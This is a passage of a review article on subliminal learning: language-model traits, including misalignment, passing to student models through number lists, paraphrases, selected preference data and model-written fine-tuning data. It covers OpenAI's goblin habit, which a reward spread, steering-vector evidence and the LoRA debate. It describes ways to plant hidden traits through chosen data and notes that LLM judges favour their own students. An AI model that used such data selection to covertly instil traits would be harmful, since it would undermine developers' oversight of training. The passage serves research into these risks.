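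The evil ruler result is easier to explain than the Spanish one. A pair in which the chosen answer is just bossier than the other would score highly and pass a filter that removes openly tyrannical text. A student could then learn bossiness from the text in the usual way. It's much harder to see how English answers could teach a model to reply in Spanish, so that result is better evidence for a hidden signal.

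Aden-Ali and colleagues also proved that, if the log-linear approximation holds and a few milder conditions are met, a student that fits the selected data well will shift its preferences in a way that correlates with the shift the system prompt would have caused. This result covers a student at the end of training, whereas the earlier proof by Cloud and colleagues covers one step of training from a shared starting point. The newer proof assumes a structure that real models have only approximately.

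### Why selected text can cross model families

Traits in number lists rarely pass between unrelated models, but the traits in selected preference data did. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the same subset worked on models with different architectures, and the Stanford slides list tests with other students for both the animals and the evil ruler. Hu and colleagues repeated the selection for sycophancy and misalignment, and these traits also reached students other than the model that did the selecting.

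Aden-Ali and colleagues' explanation is that the ψ vectors are roughly the same in all models. This is plausible for ordinary prose, because language models learn from much the same text. If one model scores an answer as more typical of a tyrant than another answer, the others probably will too. Pairs selected with OLMo will then push Llama or Qwen in the same direction.

Models share no comparable associations with random numbers. Any link between 087 and owls in one model is an accident of its training, and another model will have different links. Blank and colleagues found, for instance, that shifting OLMo's activations towards a trait made it worse at predicting number lists written by a Qwen model with the same trait. A shared base is therefore necessary, or nearly so, when the signal depends on one model's quirks, but not when it depends on associations that many models share.

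Traits can also pass between different models through data that a teacher writes. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Draganov and colleagues in which this happened when the teacher answered a broad range of questions instead of continuing lists. Choosing a teacher from another family therefore protects a developer less than the number experiments suggest. However, logit-linear selection deliberately keeps the tenth of the data that leans furthest towards a trait, and an ordinary dataset is unlikely to lean that far in any one direction by chance.

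### Paraphrases

Developers often have a model reword existing text, as Arcee did for trillions of tokens of web pages. The original text fixes the content, so the teacher model controls only the wording. Gisler, He and Qiu tested whether wording alone can pass on a trait. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026), Gisler's team found that traits passed to students through faithful paraphrases, and even through text whose content contradicted the trait. Hints in the content cannot easily explain the second result, because they would have pointed away from the trait.

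Misalignment can pass through paraphrases as well. In one experiment, a misaligned version of Llama 3.1 8B reworded answers from the Alpaca dataset after being told to preserve all the facts. Another model scored the paraphrases for alignment from 0 to 100, and the experimenters discarded everything below 78. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to 5.5% of test questions, compared with 0.3% before training. Choosing the paraphrases with the most divergence tokens raised this slightly, to 7.1%, and Schrodi and colleagues' account does predict an increase. But the average score after filtering was only about 80, so some of the remaining text probably gave slightly bad advice, which the student may have learned from.

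Rewording the prompts leaves the teacher's influence on the answers in place. Schrodi and colleagues tried it to stop transfer. Yanagisawa and colleagues tested it on worked solutions to mathematics problems and found that many students still acquired the teacher's animal preference.

Their main experiments also suggest that the best carrier depends on the model. Averaged over training, the probability of the teacher's animal rose in Qwen2.5-7B by 9.1 percentage points with number lists and 0.3 with mathematics solutions. In Gemma-3-4B, it rose by 2.2 points with number lists and 13.3 with mathematics solutions.

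### Random numbers and no teacher

*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 13 November 2026) described an experiment that used no teacher and no meaningful text. Long and Paulo took 19,990 requests to continue a list of numbers and filled in the replies with numbers drawn evenly at random from 0 to 999. They then changed a model's stated favourite animal by choosing which of these numbers to leave out of its training.

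They first trained Llama 3.2 1B on all the numbers. Next they estimated each number's influence by taking the inner product of the weight changes that training on it would cause and the weight changes that would make the model name, say, an elephant rather than one of 16 other animals. A positive result means that training on the number pushes the model towards elephants. Finally, they started again from the original model and trained it on the same lists with some of the numbers masked.

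Training on all the numbers barely changed the model's preferences. Masking the 27% that most reduced its preference for an animal often had a large effect.

| Animal | Named before training | Named after masking the numbers against it |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 17% | 80% |
| Cat | 2% | 54% |
| Lion | 13% | 47% |
| Wolf | 4% | 45% |

By contrast, masking the numbers that pushed the model hardest towards an animal made it almost stop naming that animal, while masking numbers at random made little difference. The method worked less well for some of the 17 animals than for others. The naming rates for snakes, dragons and orangutans reached only 6% to 8%, and the rate for polar bears barely changed.

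This is a very simple form of the log-linear idea. Each random number nudges the model slightly towards or away from elephants, and in the full dataset the nudges cancel. Removing many of the numbers that nudge in one direction leaves a net nudge in the other. Evidently, selecting numbers this way can unbalance the dataset, as can generating them with a teacher that loves elephants.

Long and Paulo also checked whether a few influential numbers were responsible. They ranked all the numbers by influence, divided them into ten equal groups, and masked one group at a time. The share of answers naming elephants rose steadily from 1%, when they masked the group that most increased it, to 50%, when they masked the group that most reduced it. The extreme groups had the largest effect, but they didn't account for all of it.

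The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between models made by the same recipe with a different random seed or order of training data. This is what one would expect if the links between numbers and animals are accidental. The method worked best on models that store a multi-digit number as one token, but the original experiment worked well on Qwen, which doesn't, so the two effects may not have exactly the same cause. Long and Paulo call their work preliminary and say they don't know why the method works.

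### Which predictions have failed

Each of the three accounts makes at least one prediction that experiments have contradicted, if one takes it as a complete explanation.

| Account | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token entanglement | Students won't acquire the trait from tokens that aren't entangled with it | They do, as Schrodi and colleagues found |
| Divergence tokens | A few tokens carry the trait, and the rest hardly matter | In Long and Paulo's random lists, the effect was spread across the ranking |
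| Log-linear structure | Data that instil a trait in one model instil it in others | Selected preference data often do, but number lists rarely do |

The failure counts most against token entanglement, which can now be at most a contributing cause. It counts less against the divergence account, which concerns the places where teachers would disagree. Random lists aren't a fair test of that account, because a random number generator has no trait. A teacher's influence may well be concentrated in a few tokens, even though a model can also learn from influences spread over thousands. These two ideas are compatible, because a divergence token would be a place where the correlation with the trait is unusually strong.

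The log-linear account needs the narrower assumption that models share the ψ vectors of meaningful text but not those of arbitrary numbers. Long and Paulo's results also cast some doubt on the assumption that these vectors stay fixed during fine-tuning. If they did, one could presumably rank the numbers as well before training as after it. But when Long and Paulo used influences calculated from the untrained model, masking the numbers that influenced the model against elephants raised the elephant's share only to 25–28%, far below the 80% in their main experiment. This evidence is indirect, because influence isn't the same quantity as the log-linear score, but it suggests that a number's effect on the model's favourite animal depends partly on what the model has already learned from the other numbers.

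None of the accounts predicts how much of a trait a given student will acquire. In particular, they don't explain why Qwen learned more from number lists and Gemma from mathematics.

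## November 2025 to April 2026: A verbal habit that spread through OpenAI's models

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave a teacher model a chosen trait and then looked for it in the student. OpenAI had to work backwards from a trait to its cause, after its released models started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, describes the best-documented case of a trait spreading through models that the public uses. This trait was visible to anyone who read the models' text, unlike a love of owls passed on through numbers.

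### How OpenAI found the cause

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. OpenAI looked into its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives only relative figures, so it's unclear how often a typical user would have seen either word. The company wasn't especially alarmed at the time.

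The habit got stronger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked which users were seeing it. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and in the system prompt for one of them, called Nerdy, OpenAI told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

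Mentions of goblins were rising from one model to the next. A playful prompt might produce some without any special training, but the rise led OpenAI to suspect the reinforcement learning it used to teach models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. A reward unaffected by the words would be expected to do so in about half.

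OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, but a small difference may have been enough. The method DeepSeek used for R1 compares the scores of 16 attempts at the same problem and divides the differences by the scores' standard deviation. If 12 attempts score 0.80 and four equally good ones score 0.81 because they mention a goblin, each goblin answer gets a weight of +1.73. That is the same weight each of four correct answers would get among 12 wrong ones. OpenAI hasn't said whether its own method works this way.

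The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in each, though from different starting levels. This is plausible because the same weights produce both kinds of answer, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after one system prompt can easily make it more likely after others.

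### The feedback loop and the missing experiment

OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers the model writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as fine-tuning data.
5. Training on them makes the model still more likely to produce the tic.

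The last two steps are a form of distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers or those of an earlier version.

The evidence for the first three steps is good. OpenAI measured the reward's preference and watched the habit grow in both conditions. For the fourth step, OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", but this doesn't show how much those examples affected the model. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to train the same model with and without them, and it published no such experiment.

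GPT-5.5 looks like a case of inheritance, because it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did even though OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality. But it started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. Reinforcement learning on shared weights could also explain the spread from Nerdy to other conversations without steps four and five. The model-written data therefore plausibly contributed, but its effect hasn't been measured.

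Outside researchers can study the habit under better control by generating their own data, because they can then decide exactly how many goblin replies go into a student model's training data. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers gave a small Qwen model the opening words of the Nerdy prompt and told it to include a goblin in every answer. They sampled its replies to 10,000 ordinary requests and kept only those that included a goblin. One reply, to a question about the time in Perth, cited "the ancient wisdom of the goblins".

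### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often afterwards. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. The search of GPT-5.5's data had identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as further tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

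These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees noticed that it often mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's standing prompt. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids mention of the creatures it lists, and of any other animals, unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. It hides the habit without changing the weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the goblin references.

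### Earlier evidence from neutral prompts

The copies of ChatGPT made in 2023 had already picked up its lists and summary paragraphs. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) looked for changes that developers were less likely to check for. They had Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B answer the 52,000 Alpaca instructions, which had not been chosen to bring out any particular trait. They then fine-tuned both models and Llama 2 13B on each set of answers. Two of the six resulting students had trained on their own answers.

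Response length changed most. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral each wrote more than twice as much after training on the other's answers. They can't both have been moving towards their teacher's usual length, because one of them would then have written less. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the increase either, since models trained on their own answers became slightly briefer.

The results for bias and toxicity were just as mixed. Llama 2 13B's score for bias about disability rose from 7.7% to 13.9% after it trained on the 7B model's answers, but in other cases a student became less biased even though its teacher was more biased. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six students, including at least one that had trained only on its own answers, so a fault that appears after distillation does not necessarily come from the teacher. Shimabucoro and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that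 fine-tuning can make a model lose some of its safety training.

The students' judgements followed their teachers more closely. When the researchers used Mixtral to choose the better of two answers, it agreed with people 67% of the time before training on Llama's answers and 57% after. Llama 2 7B's agreement with people rose from 52% to 56% after training on Mixtral's answers.

### Telling models apart by style

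In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots. It correctly identified which chatbot had written a new answer 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Classifiers trained on altered answers were still right 91.4% of the time when another model had paraphrased the text, and 88.9% when the words were in random order.

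The researchers then used the same method to test inheritance. When they fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time. The second test is more convincing because the copies had the same base model and the same prompts, whereas training on any shared dataset might have made the first pair more alike.

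By late 2026, nobody needed to train a classifier to identify text from the best-known models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked leading models to name the developer of the model that wrote each text, using stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both got 98% right for texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but at most 35% for the other eight developers. The guessing models usually mistook text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, and text by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason. It's also possible that the guessing models were trained on much less text by Kimi and Qwen, and so chose the closest style they could recognise.

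Very short answers can be enough to identify a model. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) used 40 one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" to identify which of 94 models had given them. The identification was correct 92.5% of the time, against 1.1% by chance. Unusual answers help most, because a model that says "petrichor" where most say "lavender" tends to say it again. In the same data, Palmyra X5, from the company Writer, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's nearest match. Writer hasn't named a base model for Palmyra X5, but Parikh points out that similar answers don't prove that one model derives from the other.

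A model's style can also change without training. Tian's *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a model continuing another model's conversation imitates the style of the earlier turns. A classifier's score for detecting that DeepSeek had replaced Claude Sonnet fell from 0.97 to 0.72 when DeepSeek took over partway through a conversation. Text that sounds like Claude may therefore come from another model that had some of Claude's writing in its context.

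### Models that give another model's name

Some models identify themselves as a competitor's product, which people often take as proof of copying. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found this confusion in 7 of 27 models and attributed it to hallucination, because the confused models' outputs differed clearly from those of the models they named. That difference is a good argument against relabelled copies but a weaker one against distillation, since a model can learn from some of another model's text and still write differently overall.

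Models still commonly misidentify themselves. In March 2026, *Some models don’t identify with their official name* reported that 38 of 102 models had claimed to be another model at least once, with rates of 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale and 39% for Kimi K2.5. A larger test in August, *who do llms self identify as*, asked 190 models short questions in eight languages without a system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but only about 8% of all answers contained one. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was nearly always Claude. But when asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified itself as ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another, so a wrong name alone is poor evidence that a model was trained on another model's output.

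A student model can pick up its teacher's identity from training data that never names the teacher. The July 2026 paper *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* fine-tuned open models on several teachers' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing every example that named a model or developer. It then asked the students who had made them. Control students trained on human answers to the same questions. The base model OLMo-3-32B claimed to be Claude in 2.8% of its answers after the control training and in 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. GPT-4o's answers raised its claims to be GPT from 45.5% to 70.5%, while those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect.

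The likely explanation is that base models learn in pretraining how Claude writes and what it is called, because the web is full of text by and about chatbots. Fine-tuning a model to write like Claude would then also lead it to call itself Claude. To test this, the experimenters had another model rewrite Sonnet's answers in broken "caveman" English, without formatting. This removed nearly all of the effect in two of three students, but the third, a DeepSeek model, kept 28 of its 66 percentage points. The students also tended to name older, more famous models than their actual teacher, which fits the name coming from pretraining. The experimenters trained each student only once, so small differences mean little.

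This resembles subliminal learning, because the data contain no mention of the trait. But a reader can see the style that transmits the trait, and the effect also occurs between model families because they were all trained on text about Claude and ChatGPT.

A model can adopt another model's name without adopting the rest of its character. In the same experiment, a large Qwen model trained on Claude's answers called itself Claude 40.3% of the time but, unlike Claude, still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China. In another July study, *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs. Three days later it no longer did so, and the experimenters suspected that Moonshot had fixed the problem. On questions that rewarded lying, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its replies, compared with 11% for Kimi K3.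 This seems to conflict with the finding that Kimi K3's stories and articles usually pass for Claude's, but the two studies used different kinds of text, and Kimi may sound like Claude in only one of them.

A model that names itself correctly may still know little about which model it is. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found in December that the latest Claude and OpenAI models could name their family but not their version.

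### Judges that favour their own students

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. If the judge also generated the training data for the model it grades, it may favour that model's answers because they resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, using each as both a teacher and a judge. Each teacher answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a Mistral and a Qwen base model on each set of answers. The judges then compared the student models' answers in pairs.

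As an example of the researchers' score, suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each judge one student of GPT-4o and one of Gemini. GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average of these two figures is 50%, and GPT-4o's is 20% above it. If Gemini favours its own student equally, the score for the pair is 20%. A score of zero means that, on balance, the judges don't favour their own students.

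With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. It isn't clear why GPT-4o and Llama were the exception, though they may simply like similar answers. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the bias shrank as the judge became less closely related to the teacher:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Score |
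|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model of the same series | 8.9% |
| A model of an older series from the same company | 2.8% |

The score also rose with the teacher's share of the training data, with no safe threshold. In a test described in the March 2026 version of the paper, another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, and the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the formatting had nearly as large an effect. The judges were therefore responding partly to style and formatting, though about half of the bias remained after either change.

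Telling GPT-4 to avoid the bias didn't help on answers that people had also graded. Correcting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap between errors that favoured its students and errors that hurt them from 17.8 to 7.3 points. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from another company, but the result for GPT-4o and Llama suggests that two companies' models can share preferences.

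### Easier to trace, but easy to miss

OpenAI could trace its models' habit of mentioning goblins because it had a word to search for. It could count the word in ChatGPT's answers, compare personalities and rewards, and find and delete examples in the fine-tuning data. These methods don't work when a list of numbers passes on a love of owls, because the list contains no such word.

Developers can also deliberately strengthen or weaken a visible trait. Shimabucoro and colleagues collected several answers to each prompt and trained the student only on the one that scored best on a chosen measure. Selecting for low toxicity reduced toxicity by up to 40%, and selecting for varied vocabulary increased vocabulary variety by up to 43%. The method requires a way to score the trait, and nobody has one for the faint signals in number lists.

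But someone first has to think of measuring the trait. OpenAI's November check included "goblin" because one researcher had noticed it, and only a later investigation found the raccoons and pigeons. One goblin in one answer is harmless, even charming, and the habit didn't show up as a drop in test scores. There is little public information about other developers' models. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) notes that xAI's documentation for Grok 4.7 contains no general measure of verbal tics, and instead cites three users' comments from a single discussion thread.

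Automatic graders may also miss the habit. In the preference leakage study, GPT-4o did little better than chance when asked to recognise its own student's answers, while a small classifier could tell the students of three teachers apart 82.4% of the time. A grader may even score the habit highly, as the Nerdy reward did. A word filter catches only the words on its list. Deleting every mention of goblins would leave the playful style that produced them, and a student model can learn that style from the rest of the text.

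## June and July 2026: What changes inside the student, and the dispute over LoRA

Lists of numbers contain no telltale word like "goblin", so researchers have to look inside the student to find out what it has learned from them. Two papers did so in June 2026. Blank and colleagues concluded that the student mostly learns to add a single direction to its internal activations. Nief and colleagues concluded that the whole effect is an artifact of LoRA, the low-compute fine-tuning method used in most of the experiments. Later work has contradicted the LoRA conclusion as worded and raised some doubts about how widely the single-direction conclusion applies.

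### The teacher's vector and the student's vector

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers for every token and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that someone adds to the activations while the model runs. A well-chosen one can make the model sound cheerful or talk like a pirate without changing its weights or prompt.

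Blank and colleagues' idea is that a system prompt about cats works much like a steering vector. To check this, they ran the base model on many requests for numbers, once with the cat prompt and once with a neutral one, and recorded the activations h at the marker that opens the model's answer. They then did the same with the trained student, using only the neutral prompt. For a request x, the two vectors are

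v(teacher) = average over x of [h(base model, cat prompt, x) − h(base model, neutral prompt, x)]

v(student) = average over x of [h(student, neutral prompt, x) − h(base model, neutral prompt, x)]

The teacher's vector measures the change the cat prompt makes in the base model's activations, and the student's vector measures the change made by training. Suppose the activations had only two numbers, and the cat prompt changed them by (1.0, 0.3) on one request and by (0.8, −0.3) on another. The average change is (0.9, 0), which keeps the effect common to both requests and removes the part that depends on the request.

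If the student learns to behave as though it had the cat prompt, the two vectors should point the same way. Their cosine similarity rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps for every trait tested. For a student trained on a neutral teacher's lists, it stayed at about 0.1. Some of the overlap could come from changes common to all such prompts, so the researchers also subtracted the part shared across traits. Each student still matched its own teacher, while the cosine similarity between unrelated traits was mostly close to zero.

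On this account, a student learns the vector from lists of numbers because the vector makes the lists easier to predict. The base model's average penalty on the cat teacher's lists was 0.727 per token. Adding the teacher's vector at half strength lowered it to 0.682, about a third of the improvement that the cat prompt itself would bring. A student can therefore reduce its penalty by learning to add something like this vector. Because the vector still affects the student's answers when somebody asks about animals, training on digits could produce a preference for cats.

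### Adding and removing the vectors

Two vectors can point in the same direction without either having a causal effect, so Blank and colleagues intervened on both vectors. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the student's vector to the untrained model | The model shows the trait much more often |
| Undo the student's change along its vector | More than half of the trait disappears |
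| Have the teacher write lists with the vector instead of the prompt | Students acquire the trait |
| Remove the vector from a prompted teacher as it writes lists | Students acquire almost none of the trait |

Undoing the change means resetting the student's activations to the base model's value along the vector, while keeping what training changed in other directions. For example, if the student's activations are (5, 2), the base model's are (2, 1), and the vector points along the first coordinate, the reset gives (2, 2).

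The last intervention is the most convincing. With that one direction removed, the teacher still had its prompt about cats and still wrote lists of numbers, but students trained on those lists learned almost nothing about cats.

The same interventions worked, to varying degrees, when the teacher wrote code, when it paraphrased ordinary text, and when the researchers created the teacher by fine-tuning. In the fine-tuned case, the student's preference for cats was weaker, at 19.2%. The student's vector alone reproduced 58% of that preference in the untrained model, and removing the vector from the student eliminated over 80% of the preference.

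Students also picked up traits other than favourite animals. One teacher had a system prompt telling it to be a pirate, but it wrote only numbers. Its student began a description of itself with "Aye matey, I be Captain Jack". Another student, whose teacher loved haiku, answered questions about rivers and gardens in three short lines.

Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains everything. In Qwen, adding it didn't fully reproduce the student's love of cats, and removing it didn't fully eliminate that preference. They also chose the layer and strength separately for each kind of test. In one test they took the student's vector from layer 10 and added it at every layer at 0.6 times its original size. In another they added the teacher's vector at layer 23 at three times its original size. Choosing settings this freely makes it easier to find one that works, so "a single vector"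 slightly oversimplifies the result.

They then replaced the prompt with vectors they chose, including random ones. Students learned these directions too, even the meaningless ones, but their behaviour changed noticeably only when the vector strongly affected the teacher's behaviour. Subliminal learning would then be a special case of a more general process in which a student copies any constant influence on its teacher, and that influence sometimes corresponds to a recognisable trait, such as a preference for cats.

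### Which animals transfer, and to which models

If this is right, a trait should transfer only when a vector can produce it. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. They measured how often the untrained Qwen model named each animal when steered with the teacher's vector, and how often a trained student named it. The correlation between the two rates was 0.752. Steering never produced raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of the four transferred to students. Steering worked well for peacocks, but training didn't until students made ten passes through the data instead of two.

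The correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions. Some animals may be hard to get out of Qwen by any method, in which case steering and training would fail together even if they worked differently. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a November 2026 paper from Carnegie Mellon University, Feng, Springer and colleagues later got strong transfer for both frogs and rabbits with a very small LoRA adapter and a higher learning rate, though they ran only one student for each animal. Still, steering with an averaged vector can evidently identify traits that transfer easily but can't rule out transfer for the rest.

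The vector also fits the idea that traits rarely pass between different models because the links between animals and numbers are accidental and specific to one model's weights. Adding the vector makes a model praise cats and also shifts its preference for certain digits. Filtering the number lists removes any praise of cats and leaves only the accidental shifts in digit preference.

Blank and colleagues trained Qwen students of several sizes on lists generated by the 7-billion-weight model. The student of the same size named cats in 67.7% of its answers, up from 2.0% before training. For the four other sizes, that share changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Models in the same family therefore did not pass on the preference when they came from separate pretraining runs. Feng and colleagues found slight transfer between families when they used far more data. After training on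 a million lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none in 1,000 before. Qwen students trained on the same lists named cats in 57% to 80% of answers.

### An inverted U

Nief and colleagues started from a practical puzzle: why does the effect come and go? They ran about 10,000 experiments, most of them on the same Qwen model, and varied the rank of the LoRA adapter. The rank sets how many independent directions the correction to each weight matrix can have. These are the percentages of answers that named the teacher's animal:

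| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

Nief and colleagues found that transfer mostly rises with rank and then falls, in an inverted U, and that the rank at which it peaks differs by animal. They found no transfer under full fine-tuning, and neither did Blank and colleagues in Qwen, Llama or OLMo. The title of Nief and colleagues' paper therefore calls subliminal learning a LoRA artifact. If that were true, a developer could avoid the problem by paying for full fine-tuning.

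The table explains some of the earlier confusion. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open models and found the effect for only four animals. At a higher rank, the effect would have been much stronger for eagles and wolves.

### Tuning the learning rate

Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0002, at every rank. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and the best value may depend on the rank. They set α equal to r, which reduces LoRA's correction, (α/r)BA, to BA. At rank 1, BA is one column of B multiplied by one row of A, while at rank 256 it is the sum of 256 such products. If each number in A and B moves by about the same amount per step, the larger sum grows faster, so a rate that is about right for rank 32 can leave a rank-1 student almost unchanged.

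Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U when every rank used the same learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell more or less steadily up to rank 256. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student named them 3% of the time.

So the learning rate explained the left half of the curve, while the right half was a real effect that appeared only with small datasets. With 500,000 different lists, transfer was strong at every LoRA rank tested and under full fine-tuning. The amount of data that full fine-tuning needed varied by animal, and a love of dogs transferred only with a million lists.

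| Teacher's animal | Different lists | Student | Trait rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10,000 | Rank 8 | 62% |
| Cat | 10,000 | Rank 128 | 0% |
| Cat | 10,000 | Rank 128, with a penalty on large corrections | 78% |
| Owl | 250,000 | Rank 2 | 98% |
| Owl | 250,000 | Rank 256 | 96% |
| Owl | 1,000,000 | Full fine-tuning | 86% |

Repeating a small dataset was a poor substitute for using a larger one. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 10,000 lists up to 40 times. The students' preference for cats kept rising slowly, but at high ranks it never reached the level achieved with two passes over 25,800 different lists.

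The third row of the table suggests why rank matters. The penalty there multiplies every number in A and B by 1 − ηλ after each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.0002 and λ = 100, for instance, each step shrinks the numbers by 2%. The penalty raised the trait from nothing to 78%. This is surprising because developers use such penalties to stop a model from drifting too far from where it started, which one might expect to suppress a hidden trait.

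Feng and colleagues' explanation is that a student can fit the lists either by memorising them one by one, which takes a complicated change to the weights, or by picking up the teacher's general tendency, which takes a simple one. A low rank or a penalty rules out much of the complicated change, and more lists make memorising harder. All three push the student towards the simple change, which brings the trait with it. This fits Blank and colleagues' single vector well, and in the penalised student at rank 128, nearly all of the change lay along one direction in each weight matrix.

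The fully fine-tuned owl student fits this pattern less well. Its change was spread over nearly 2,000 directions per matrix by the researchers' measure, and the strongest direction held only 1% of the change's squared size. Yet when the researchers kept only the eight strongest directions and scaled them up to the size of the whole change, the student showed the trait as often as before. The trait seems to have been in a few directions, alongside a lot of other learning.

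They also expect the best rank to depend on the trait. A preference for one animal may need only one direction, but the skills and hidden triggers that other researchers have transferred may need several.

### What is left of the artifact claim

Subliminal learning also happens without LoRA, so it isn't a LoRA artifact in the sense of the title. But the title does reflect a real difference at 10,000 lists, the size of most published experiments, where a prompted teacher passes on a preference easily with low-rank LoRA and hardly at all under full fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes all the weights on a few thousand answers from a prompted copy of the same model probably runs little risk from subliminal learning. Laboratories that train on hundreds of thousands of such answers can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent it.

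Two features of the reply's experiments also limit how far its results generalise. All one million lists came from a teacher with the same strong trait, which makes the data much purer than any dataset a company would put together. And for each rank, Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that gave the most transfer among students that still wrote coherent text, whereas developers usually pick the one that best predicts examples held back from training. When Feng and colleagues used the developers' method, the cat and dolphin traits still transferred best at low rank, but the owl and dog traits transferred little at any rank. Much of the risk may therefore depend on settings that people choose without considering hidden traits.

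In the group's preliminary experiments that summer, students trained on preference pairs chosen by logit-linear selection showed the opposite trend, with transfer growing as the LoRA rank rose. The full study, which used more datasets, did not find this trend. Wherever the trait transferred, low-rank students acquired it more strongly than fully fine-tuned ones, and the differences among LoRA ranks were small or absent. The earlier result was probably an artifact of the first setup.

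### Traits that the answers don't show

Some experiments may miss a trait because of how they measure it. Besides collecting answers, Feng and colleagues gave students the start of a sentence, such as "My favorite animal is the", and measured the probability of the teacher's animal as the next word. This probability changed before the sampled answers did. In one run with full fine-tuning, the student almost never named cats for the first thousand steps, and then the rate seemed to jump. The probability of "cat" had been rising smoothly from the start.

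The delay probably comes from how tokens are sampled from the model. Many models use a setting that discards unlikely tokens before one is drawn at random. Suppose the setting keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities total at least 80%, and the student gives "panda" 0.50, "dolphin" 0.32 and "cat" 0.10. The first two total 82%, so "cat" is discarded and never appears in the student's answers. Training could have raised the probability of "cat" tenfold, from 0.01, and a thousand sampled answers would not reveal the increase.

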